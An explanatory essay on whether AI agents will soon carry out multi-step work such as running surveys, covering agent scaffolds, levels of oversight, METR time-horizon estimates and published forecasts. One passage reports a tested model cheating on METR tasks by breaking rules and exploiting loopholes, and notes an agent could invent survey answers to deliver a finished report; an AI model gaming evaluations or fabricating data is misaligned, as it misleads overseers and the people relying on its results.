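# Will AI agents that run surveys and other multi-step tasks become widely deployed within a few years, and how could they be supervised?

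## What the forecast says and what would count as it coming true

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using software tools and reacting to the results. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on their own they take in text and produce text. A chatbot can advise a researcher on how to run a survey, while an agent with the right accounts can build the questionnaire online, pay a recruitment company to find respondents, download their answers and write up the findings.

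The forecast is that agents will routinely carry out multi-step research of this kind within a few years. Versions of this forecast appear in company announcements, polls of researchers and policy papers, and differ mainly in how much of the work people would still do.

An early, cautious account came from a May 2024 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on what makes a system an agent. They proposed four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: pursuing complex goals, working in a complex environment, planning independently and adapting to events, and acting directly instead of giving advice. During the workshop they asked one agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch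 in Washington, D.C., and it got both the title and the branch wrong. In earlier tests, it had once reserved the correct book at a different branch and once succeeded completely.

In their workshop report, Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were not particularly useful at the time and that widespread adoption did not seem likely without further advances. Many researchers, executives and founders were betting on those advances. The report left open whether they were right or agents would remain "primarily research curiosities" over the coming years. Toner and colleagues did expect agents to spread first in fields where developers learn quickly whether the agent did well, such as software engineering and customer support. Surveys fit that description poorly because a badly worded question can still produce answers that look usable, without the visible failure that faulty code often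 causes when run.

People still disagree about what "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Qualtrics, which sells survey software and AI tools for research, concedes in *From research cycles to decision engine* that much of what vendors call an AI research agent is just task automation. A poll that asks firms whether they "use agents" will therefore count some products that do not choose their own next step.

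### How an agent works

The model in an agent acts on websites and files only through a second piece of software, the scaffold (also called a harness), which gives it tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a town library wants to know whether residents would visit on Sundays. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as a command to create an online form with six questions. The scaffold passes the command to the survey platform and adds the platform's reply, such as the new form's address or an error message, to a record of the work so far. The scaffold then sends the updated record back to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The cycle repeats until the model marks the work as complete, the scaffold reaches a limit on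 time or money, or a person stops it.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes multi-step agents from simpler software by who controls the program. In a multi-step agent, the developer decides which functions exist, and the model determines which of them to run, when and how. Because every action passes through the scaffold, the developer can also add approval steps, where the scaffold holds certain tool calls until a person consents.

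### A survey project in twelve steps

A survey looks like one task, but its parts make very different demands on whoever carries them out.

| Step | What the work needs | Effect on respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research question | Text | None yet |
| 2. Study design | Text | Settles what they will go through |
| 3. Sample size | Text and a calculation | Settles how many take part |
| 4. Questionnaire | Text | Settles what they will read |
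| 5. Consent and ethics | Text, and an ethics committee's decision where the rules call for one | Settles what they agree to |
| 6. Building the form | An account on a survey platform | None before launch |
| 7. Testing the form | The same account, perhaps a few paid testers | Small |
| 8. Recruiting | An account, money and a pool of participants | Direct |
| 9. Monitoring | Access to the live study and its messages | Direct |
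| 10. Cleaning the data | Data files and code | Direct, if a rejected answer costs someone payment |
| 11. Analysis | Data files and code | Mainly privacy |
| 12. Report | Text and the results | Privacy, and the use others make of the findings |

A chatbot could draft the text for the first five steps and the last. Recruiting is the first step where mistakes waste money and other people's time. Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies, describes its process in *Studies*, a page of its technical documentation. A researcher creates an editable draft and then publishes it. Prolific then checks the account balance, reserves the money needed, looks for suitable participants and emails them. The researcher can still pause the study, but this only stops new recruitment. People already taking part can finish, even if they have seen a bad question.

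Software can issue these commands without anyone at the keyboard. Prolific's *Introduction* to its programming interface lists functions for publishing studies, approving or rejecting submissions, paying bonuses and messaging participants. Prolific also offers a connector that lets agents launch studies directly, and advertises it chiefly to developers who want human judgements of AI models. MCP.so's *Prolific Mcp Server*, a directory entry for a connector of this type, includes a warning that publishing spends real money, that there is no practice mode, and that users should review the draft and the reward before approving the call. Technical access is therefore already commercially available, but it is uncertain how well agents would use it and how often researchers would give it to them.

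In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) suggest three questions for deciding which steps to hand over to an AI agent: whether a qualified person can spot a failure by inspecting the output, whether anyone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what happens if the decision is wrong. For example, a colleague can recheck a sample-size calculation in minutes, but nobody can take back an invitation once it is sent. In their worked example, which draws on a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, researchers keep control of the survey's purpose, seed questions, weighting, interpretation and final coding (the sorting of free-text answers into categories). An AI interviewer may rephrase questions and ask follow-ups within approved bounds. Wu and colleagues also want researchers to write the first version of the protocol and the coding themselves, since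 people who start from a machine's draft tend to stay close to it. This advice comes from a discussion and has not yet been tested in a trial. They propose a pilot to compare an AI interviewer with a human one and with a fixed questionnaire.

### Three forms of the forecast

"Agents will run surveys" could mean that a researcher asks an agent for help with wording, or that nobody at a company looks at a study until the agent delivers the report. It helps to split the forecast into three forms, each with its own test. In these tests, a routine study is a short questionnaire on an uncontroversial subject, with adult volunteers from an online panel and a standard analysis.

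| Form | What agents do | What people do | Test, by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Assist with single steps, such as drafting questions or cleaning data | Run the project | A quarter of the people who run surveys for work regularly use an agent for at least one step |
| Middle | Carry out most steps of a routine study, including recruiting | Approve at least the questionnaire, the launch and the report | A quarter of new routine studies run this way |
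| Strong | Carry out every step of a routine study unattended | Set the topic and the budget, then receive the report | A quarter of new routine studies run this way |

"Widely" is the vaguest word in the forecast, because the shares of firms, workers and studies that use agents can differ greatly. If ten of a company's 1,000 employees use an agent, the company counts as a user in a survey of firms, but only 1% of its workers do in a survey of workers. If those ten people run most of the company's surveys, the share of studies could be well above half. The weak form of the forecast is about help to individuals, so the share of workers is the right measure. The other two forms are about studies, and they are harder to test because someone has to know how each study was done. Figures for firms or workers are only a rough substitute.

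The threshold of a quarter is a judgement, meant to require use beyond enthusiasts but not by a majority. Some market researchers expect far more. Qualtrics' *Research Teams Not Using AI are Four Times More Likely to Lose* (2025) describes a poll in which 78% of more than 3,000 market researchers said that agents would handle more than half of projects "end-to-end" within three years, although only 15% were actively using agents. Qualtrics sells products in this market, and its announcement doesn't define "end-to-end", so respondents may have had either the middle or the strong form in mind. The poll dates from the third quarter of 2025, so their three years end in 2028. This forecast's deadline, the end of 2029, allows a year more and would normally still count as "a few years" away.

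The strong form needs particular care because projects labeled "end-to-end" often leave important choices to people. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) identifies three such choices: the research area, the specific question, and which results to report. For example, the developers of The AI Scientist-v2, a system that produces machine-learning papers, picked its most promising complete output for submission. The 2026 paper's own system leaves only the first choice to a person, who describes an area in a sentence or two. The agent then writes and selects its own question, and the researchers report every run. All five reported runs produced a finished paper, but these studies used open data and a laptop, so they didn't need to recruit participants. Where agents have run studies with real participants, as in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), people launched and monitored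 the experiment by hand, which would fall short of the strong form. A study that needed an ethics committee's approval could still meet it, because the committee decides only whether the study may take place.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

Evidence for the forecast can be about capability, reliability or deployment, which are easy to confuse. An agent is capable of a task if it succeeds in at least some attempts. Its reliability depends on how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and changed conditions, and on how predictable and limited its failures are. It is deployed when people regularly use it for real work, not just in a pilot or demonstration.

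The library agent of 2024 was capable of reserving a book, since it once reserved the right one at the right branch, but it was not reliable. A later version that succeeded every time would still not be deployed if the library barred automated accounts, or if readers found it quicker to click the button themselves. Deployment doesn't prove reliability either, because a firm may tolerate an agent that often fails if someone can easily catch its errors.

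Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than users give them. It cites an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how difficult a task is for people and the second measures how long the machine runs. Users also have good reason to keep tasks short if the tool fails half the time on long ones, which could explain part of the gap.

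### Autonomy and oversight

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving. The term does not imply that the agent has a will of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, explicitly limits it to automation without a human in the loop. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer could require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let one that only does sums run all day with nobody watching.

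Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. In a survey, an operator writes the questionnaire and asks the agent for alternative wordings. A collaborator shares the work, perhaps leaving the literature review to the agent and doing the analysis. A consultant lets the agent plan and lead, and answers its questions about aims and preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent, for instance to spend money. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop. The weak form of the forecast corresponds to the first two roles, the middle form to the consultant and the approver, and the strong form to the observer.

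Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, whose top level is a system that creates and executes new code. Read literally, this definition would put an agent that writes its own analysis script at the top level even if a researcher had to approve every line. Their main argument, that risks to people grow as users cede control, does not depend on how the top level is defined. For surveys, the user's role is the more informative measure, because the main hazards come from launching a study and dealing with respondents, neither of which requires new code.

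Oversight is how people learn what an agent is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. In one arrangement, a person approves each action, which is the default in Claude Code. The person sees every tool call before it takes effect, but a long project may involve hundreds. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged approver can slip into "meaningless rubber stamping".

A person who monitors a run lets the agent proceed and interrupts when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, which is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure whether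 they came at the right moments. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic used its own model to classify agent actions on its public interface and estimates that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its example was sending an email to a customer, and a survey invitation is similarly hard to take back.

The lightest kind of supervision is to review the result, which for a survey means reading the report after the respondents have answered and the money has been spent. Wu and colleagues think a final sign-off has little value when the researcher cannot assess how the evidence was produced, and they ask for records of the questions each respondent actually received. The middle form of the forecast can combine all of these arrangements, with approval steps before the launch and other costly actions, monitoring while the study is live, and a review of the data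 and the report at the end.

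## Reasoning from error rates, task length and the speed of adoption

Much of the argument about this forecast relies on general reasoning rather than trials. Sceptics point out that small errors add up over a long project, while optimists point out that the length of tasks agents can complete is growing rapidly. People also disagree about how quickly organisations take up a tool once it works.

### Small errors over many steps

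If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. At a 95% success rate per step, the agent would complete the twelve-step survey without error 54% of the time (0.95^12), so it would get at least one step wrong in nearly half of its surveys. At 99% per step, it would complete 89% of them without error.

That calculation ignores the agent's ability to catch and fix errors. An agent often receives an error message when a form fails to save or a script crashes, and it can try again. Suppose it notices a share c of its failures and retries each once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cp. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, a step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole survey 87% of the time. This is almost as good as an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time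 but never checks its work.

The assumption about retries is optimistic. An agent that failed because a website timed out may well succeed on the second attempt, but one that misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again. If only half of the retries work, the chance that the whole survey succeeds falls to 69%. For the questionnaire, c is likely to be low, since bad questions rarely cause a visible failure. A second attempt at recruiting also costs money.

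Errors at different steps are probably not independent either. An agent that misreads the research question may get the questionnaire, the analysis and the report all wrong. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors spoils fewer studies. With a 95% success rate at every step, the chance of an error-free study could range from 40%, if no two errors ever fell in the same study, to 95%, if they all fell in the same studies.

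A single value of p is also unrealistic for such different kinds of work. If each of twelve steps succeeds 95% of the time, the overall chance of success is 54%. Eleven steps at 99% and one at 60% give the same overall chance, but a person who takes over the weak step and does it without error raises it to about 90%. Taking over one step when all twelve are at 95% raises it only to 57%.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff suggest that agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those in one kind of specialised programming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's rates for broader categories from August to October 2026 as 69% for communication,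 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are a company's estimates about AI research, and launching a training run has little in common with launching a survey. But all the rates are well below 95%, and differences this large favour the middle form of the forecast, in which people still do or approve particular steps.

### Measuring a task by its length

The number of steps in a project is partly arbitrary, since recruiting could count as one step or ten. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This choice also reflects an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

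Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest results. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length where it crosses 80%.

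Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. In data from Kwa and colleagues, the human success rate fell to about 50% on tasks lasting an hour and a half.

Time horizons have grown quickly, but the estimated rate depends on the years included. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year, and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with METR data up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Doubling times of four and seven months are therefore reasonable fast and slow assumptions. The faster figure is less certain because it rests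 on fewer models and a shorter history.

The trend has held up better under reanalysis than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large equals about five to eight months of progress at the doubling times above. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time as well.

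A doubling of the time horizon can represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as half-hour tasks. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so it is more reasonable to project from recent horizons than from early ones, at least within the range METR has tested.

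AI itself could shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from higher spending.

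### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warned in May 2026, when it published its first result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. To estimate an agent's time horizon accurately, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails, and the set has almost no tasks that the best agents usually fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

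The rules for scoring can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting loopholes in it, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. R&D World lists the three horizons that METR obtained:

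| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts also removed the data for several long tasks, which is one reason the interval for the middle figure is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Surveys raise the same scoring problem, because an agent can fill gaps in its data with invented answers and still deliver a finished report.

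### A forty-hour study

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple formula for using an agent's 50% horizon to estimate its chance of success on longer projects. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then S(t) = 2^(−t/H), where H is its 50% horizon. Every further H hours of work cut the chance of success in half, just as each half-life halves the amount of a radioactive substance.

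If a routine survey takes a skilled person 40 hours and the agent has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR can measure reliably, the agent's chance of completing the survey is S(40) = 2^(−2.5), or 18%. The formula is equivalent to the p^n calculation. With twelve equal steps of 3 hours 20 minutes, the agent would have an 87% chance of completing each one. The earlier figure of 95% per step would require a horizon of about 45 hours, well beyond the measured range.

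The agent needs a horizon of about 124 hours to have an 80% chance of completing the study. Growing from 16 hours to 124 would take about one year if horizons double every four months and 21 months if they double every seven. A 99% chance requires a horizon of about 2,760 hours, which is more than a year of full-time human work. Reaching that would take about two and a half years at the faster rate and more than four at the slower one.

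Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula predicts 5.2 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026). Hamilton added a second number, k, to describe how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. A k of 0.6 gives agents a higher predicted success rate than the constant-rate formula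 on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and a lower one on shorter tasks.

Hamilton's curve is a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k). METR uses a log-logistic curve, which simplifies to S(t) = 1/(1 + t/H) when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies all three curves to the 40-hour study. The waiting times are calculated from a starting horizon of 16 hours, and each range covers doubling times from four to seven months.

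| Curve | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Horizon needed for 80% | Wait for 80% | Horizon needed for 99% | Wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 18% | 124 hours | 12–21 months | 2,760 hours | 2.5–4.3 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 30% | 265 hours | 16–28 months | 46,400 hours | 3.8–6.7 years |
| Log-logistic | 29% | 160 hours | 13–23 months | 3,960 hours | 2.7–4.6 years |

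METR's chart reached its 16-hour limit in May 2026, about three years and seven months before the forecast's deadline at the end of 2029. All three curves reach an 80% success rate well before the deadline, even with the slower doubling time. The constant-rate and log-logistic curves reach 99% by the deadline only with the faster doubling time, and the Weibull curve does not reach it in time with either. Ord considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain because the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

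An agent's failure rate also may not actually fall as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours. The average success rate is then 58% for eight-hour tasks and 45% for 16-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 58% at eight hours would give 34% at 16. The average declines more slowly because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

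*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that horizon curves cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same tasks instead. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models suggested that failure rates rise during a task, though long tasks may instead be harder for agents than their human times suggest. In the newer data, the evidence of rising failure rates disappeared when Zhao included only tasks with measured human times. Zhao is the only author and states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, so the derivation needs independent checking.

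Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. The 18% to 30% rate in the table is an average over many possible 40-hour projects, so the rate for a particular kind of routine study could be much higher or lower. An organisation that runs the same kind of study every month could measure that rate by testing the agent on it.

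### From software tasks to surveys

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Building an online form, cleaning a data file and writing analysis code can all fit that description, unlike choosing a useful survey question, judging whether respondents will understand it and dealing with their complaints. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents also did worse when tasks were messier or when people judged the result as a whole.

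*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer METR study published on 20 November, includes more work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the study adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some AI abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result bears more directly on surveys than the coding scores do, because a test of AI, like a questionnaire, has to measure what its author intends.

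Agents can do much worse on real work than on a benchmark, as OpenAI's internal figures show. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a horizon of 16 hours, Ord's formula would give about 88% for a three-hour task and 77% for a six-hour one. If three and six hours are the typical lengths of tasks in the two groups, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of only about three to four hours. With a four-hour horizon, the chance of completing the 40-hour study is one in a thousand if the failure rate is constant, and 6% to 9% with the other two curves.

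Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the 80% horizon, which he puts at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. If agents failed at a constant rate, a four-hour horizon would imply an 80% horizon of an hour or more. The 16-minute figure is far lower, so agents at OpenAI seem to fail at many short tasks as well. This is evidence against the idea that breaking a survey into small steps would make each step safe.

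OpenAI's success rates have nevertheless risen quickly, from 23% to 46% for the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% for the longer ones between March and October. These figures imply that the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months under Ord's formula, or every four to five months under the log-logistic curve. Performance on real work may therefore be improving about as fast as on the benchmark, though from a much lower level, or distinctly more slowly, depending on which curve is used. Assuming a four-hour horizon in October 2026 and a constant failure rate, agents would reach an 80% chance of completing the study in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in the autumn of 2029 if it doubles every seven.

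Part of the difference comes from how people measure human time. METR's professionals come to each task without background, like a new contractor, and Naam cites estimates that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an experienced survey researcher forty hours could therefore be several times longer on METR's scale, which would further lower the agent's chances.

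A survey can also be easier than its length suggests. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could share them out. Sorting a thousand free-text answers into categories may take a person several days, but each answer is a small and largely separate job. If such work makes up half of the 40 hours, the connected part of the study takes only 20 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would have a 42% chance of completing that part.

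### How fast agents could spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy at the speed at which people and institutions change, even if the models improve much faster. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption, and wider diffusion. In their view, success on a test is weak evidence about the later stages, because professional work involves much more than answering exam questions.

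Electricity is one of their main historical examples. Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, but factories took nearly forty more years to gain much productivity from electric power. Replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor brought little benefit. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around many smaller motors.

Software agents need much less rebuilding. They can work through the websites and programming interfaces that researchers already use, and Prolific offers a connector for them. A supplier can also improve the model for all customers at once, whereas each factory had to buy and install its own motors. Use can grow fast where conditions are favourable. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI makes these agents,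 employs people who know their weaknesses and has unusual reasons to pay for them, so its experience is a poor guide to adoption at a market research firm or a town library. Adoption rates among ordinary firms and workers are better evidence.

Existing interfaces remove the cost of installation, but an organisation still has to decide who approves a questionnaire, who answers to the client for a mistake and how a team reviews work that none of its members did. These arrangements are the nearest equivalent to the factory's new layout. They hardly matter for the weak form of the forecast, since a researcher who asks for help with wording still runs the project. The middle form requires some new procedures, and the strong form requires an organisation to give up the checks that would normally show it that something had gone wrong.

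The time needed for checking helps to explain why the middle form could spread well before agents are highly reliable. Suppose a person spends eight hours checking an agent's work on the 40-hour study, finds every failure and redoes each failed study from the beginning. If the agent succeeds 18% of the time, the person spends an average of 41 hours per study, which is longer than doing it without the agent. The average falls to 26 hours at a 54% success rate and 16 hours at 80%. Repairing a failed study would usually take less time than starting again, which makes the agent more attractive. But checks miss some failures, and some failures reach respondents before anyone can correct them.

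By this reasoning, organisations have a reason to adopt supervised agents at success rates between 50% and 80%, and they could start with the kinds of study that already work. If agents reach 80% between mid-2028 and late 2029, as OpenAI's figures suggest, an organisation that waits for that rate will have at most a year and a half left before the deadline. Adoption in that time would be extraordinarily fast compared with factory electrification, but it is less demanding for a new function in survey software that people already pay for.

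Unattended use also takes longer to justify, because rare failures are hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds in at least 80% of its studies, an organisation needs 14 successes in a row. For the same confidence in a 99% success rate, it needs about 300 in a row, and somebody has to check each study.

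## Published forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Forecasters can allow for things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new law or a shortage of computing power. Their forecasts are most useful when the question is exact enough to score later and the forecaster has no commercial interest in the answer. Many published forecasts about agents are too vague to score. Process Excellence Network's *IEEE study* (2025) describes a poll in which 96% of 400 technology leaders expected agentic AI to accelerate in 2026. Almost any growth would have made that prediction correct.

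The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in grading its own predictions in public. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Longer-range forecasts are harder to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast general AI by 2027, and rates four as open or too early to call.

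Few forecasts cover surveys. The Qualtrics poll of market researchers does, but most others concern software tasks, company revenue or general AI, and need some adapting before they apply to a town library's questionnaire.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

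METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. That result accounted for most of the growth that the experts had expected by December. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would exceed all three medians.

The institute also asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos result, so a model would reach that length between late 2026 and early 2027 at the doubling times of four to seven months used earlier. The median expert apparently expected growth to slow sharply, although many panelists probably answered before they could see the Mythos result.

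An agent at that level would complete the 40-hour study 33% to 56% of the time, depending on which of the three curves applies. Under the earlier assumptions about checking, this would save a supervisor 5 to 14 of the 40 hours. Supervised use would therefore start saving time at about the forecast's deadline or just after it if the experts are right, or a year or two before it if the superforecasters are right. Both dates are for tasks like METR's, and agents have done worse on real work.

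The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts still predicted much slower progress than leaders of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

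The panel's question on workplace use covers generative AI in general. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a page on the prediction site Manifold, gives the experts' forecasts as 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Bets on the site were slightly higher for 2030, with the midpoint between 20% and 25%, but very little money was at stake. An hour counts as assisted even if a chatbot only helped with an email, so the share involving agents must be smaller. But the total covers all workers, including nurses and drivers, and people who run surveys probably use AI more than average. The forecast is compatible with the weak form and is little evidence for or against the middle form.

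### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, recommends Kokotajlo partly on his record in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He says a piece Kokotajlo wrote four years earlier reads like a slightly garbled history of what then happened.

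By the group's definitions, an AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's later statements show how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved their median dates.

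| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in November followed METR's report on the speed of AI development at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even under the fastest version of their own model, less than three months old, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4%. They now also see a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would include every step of a routine survey.

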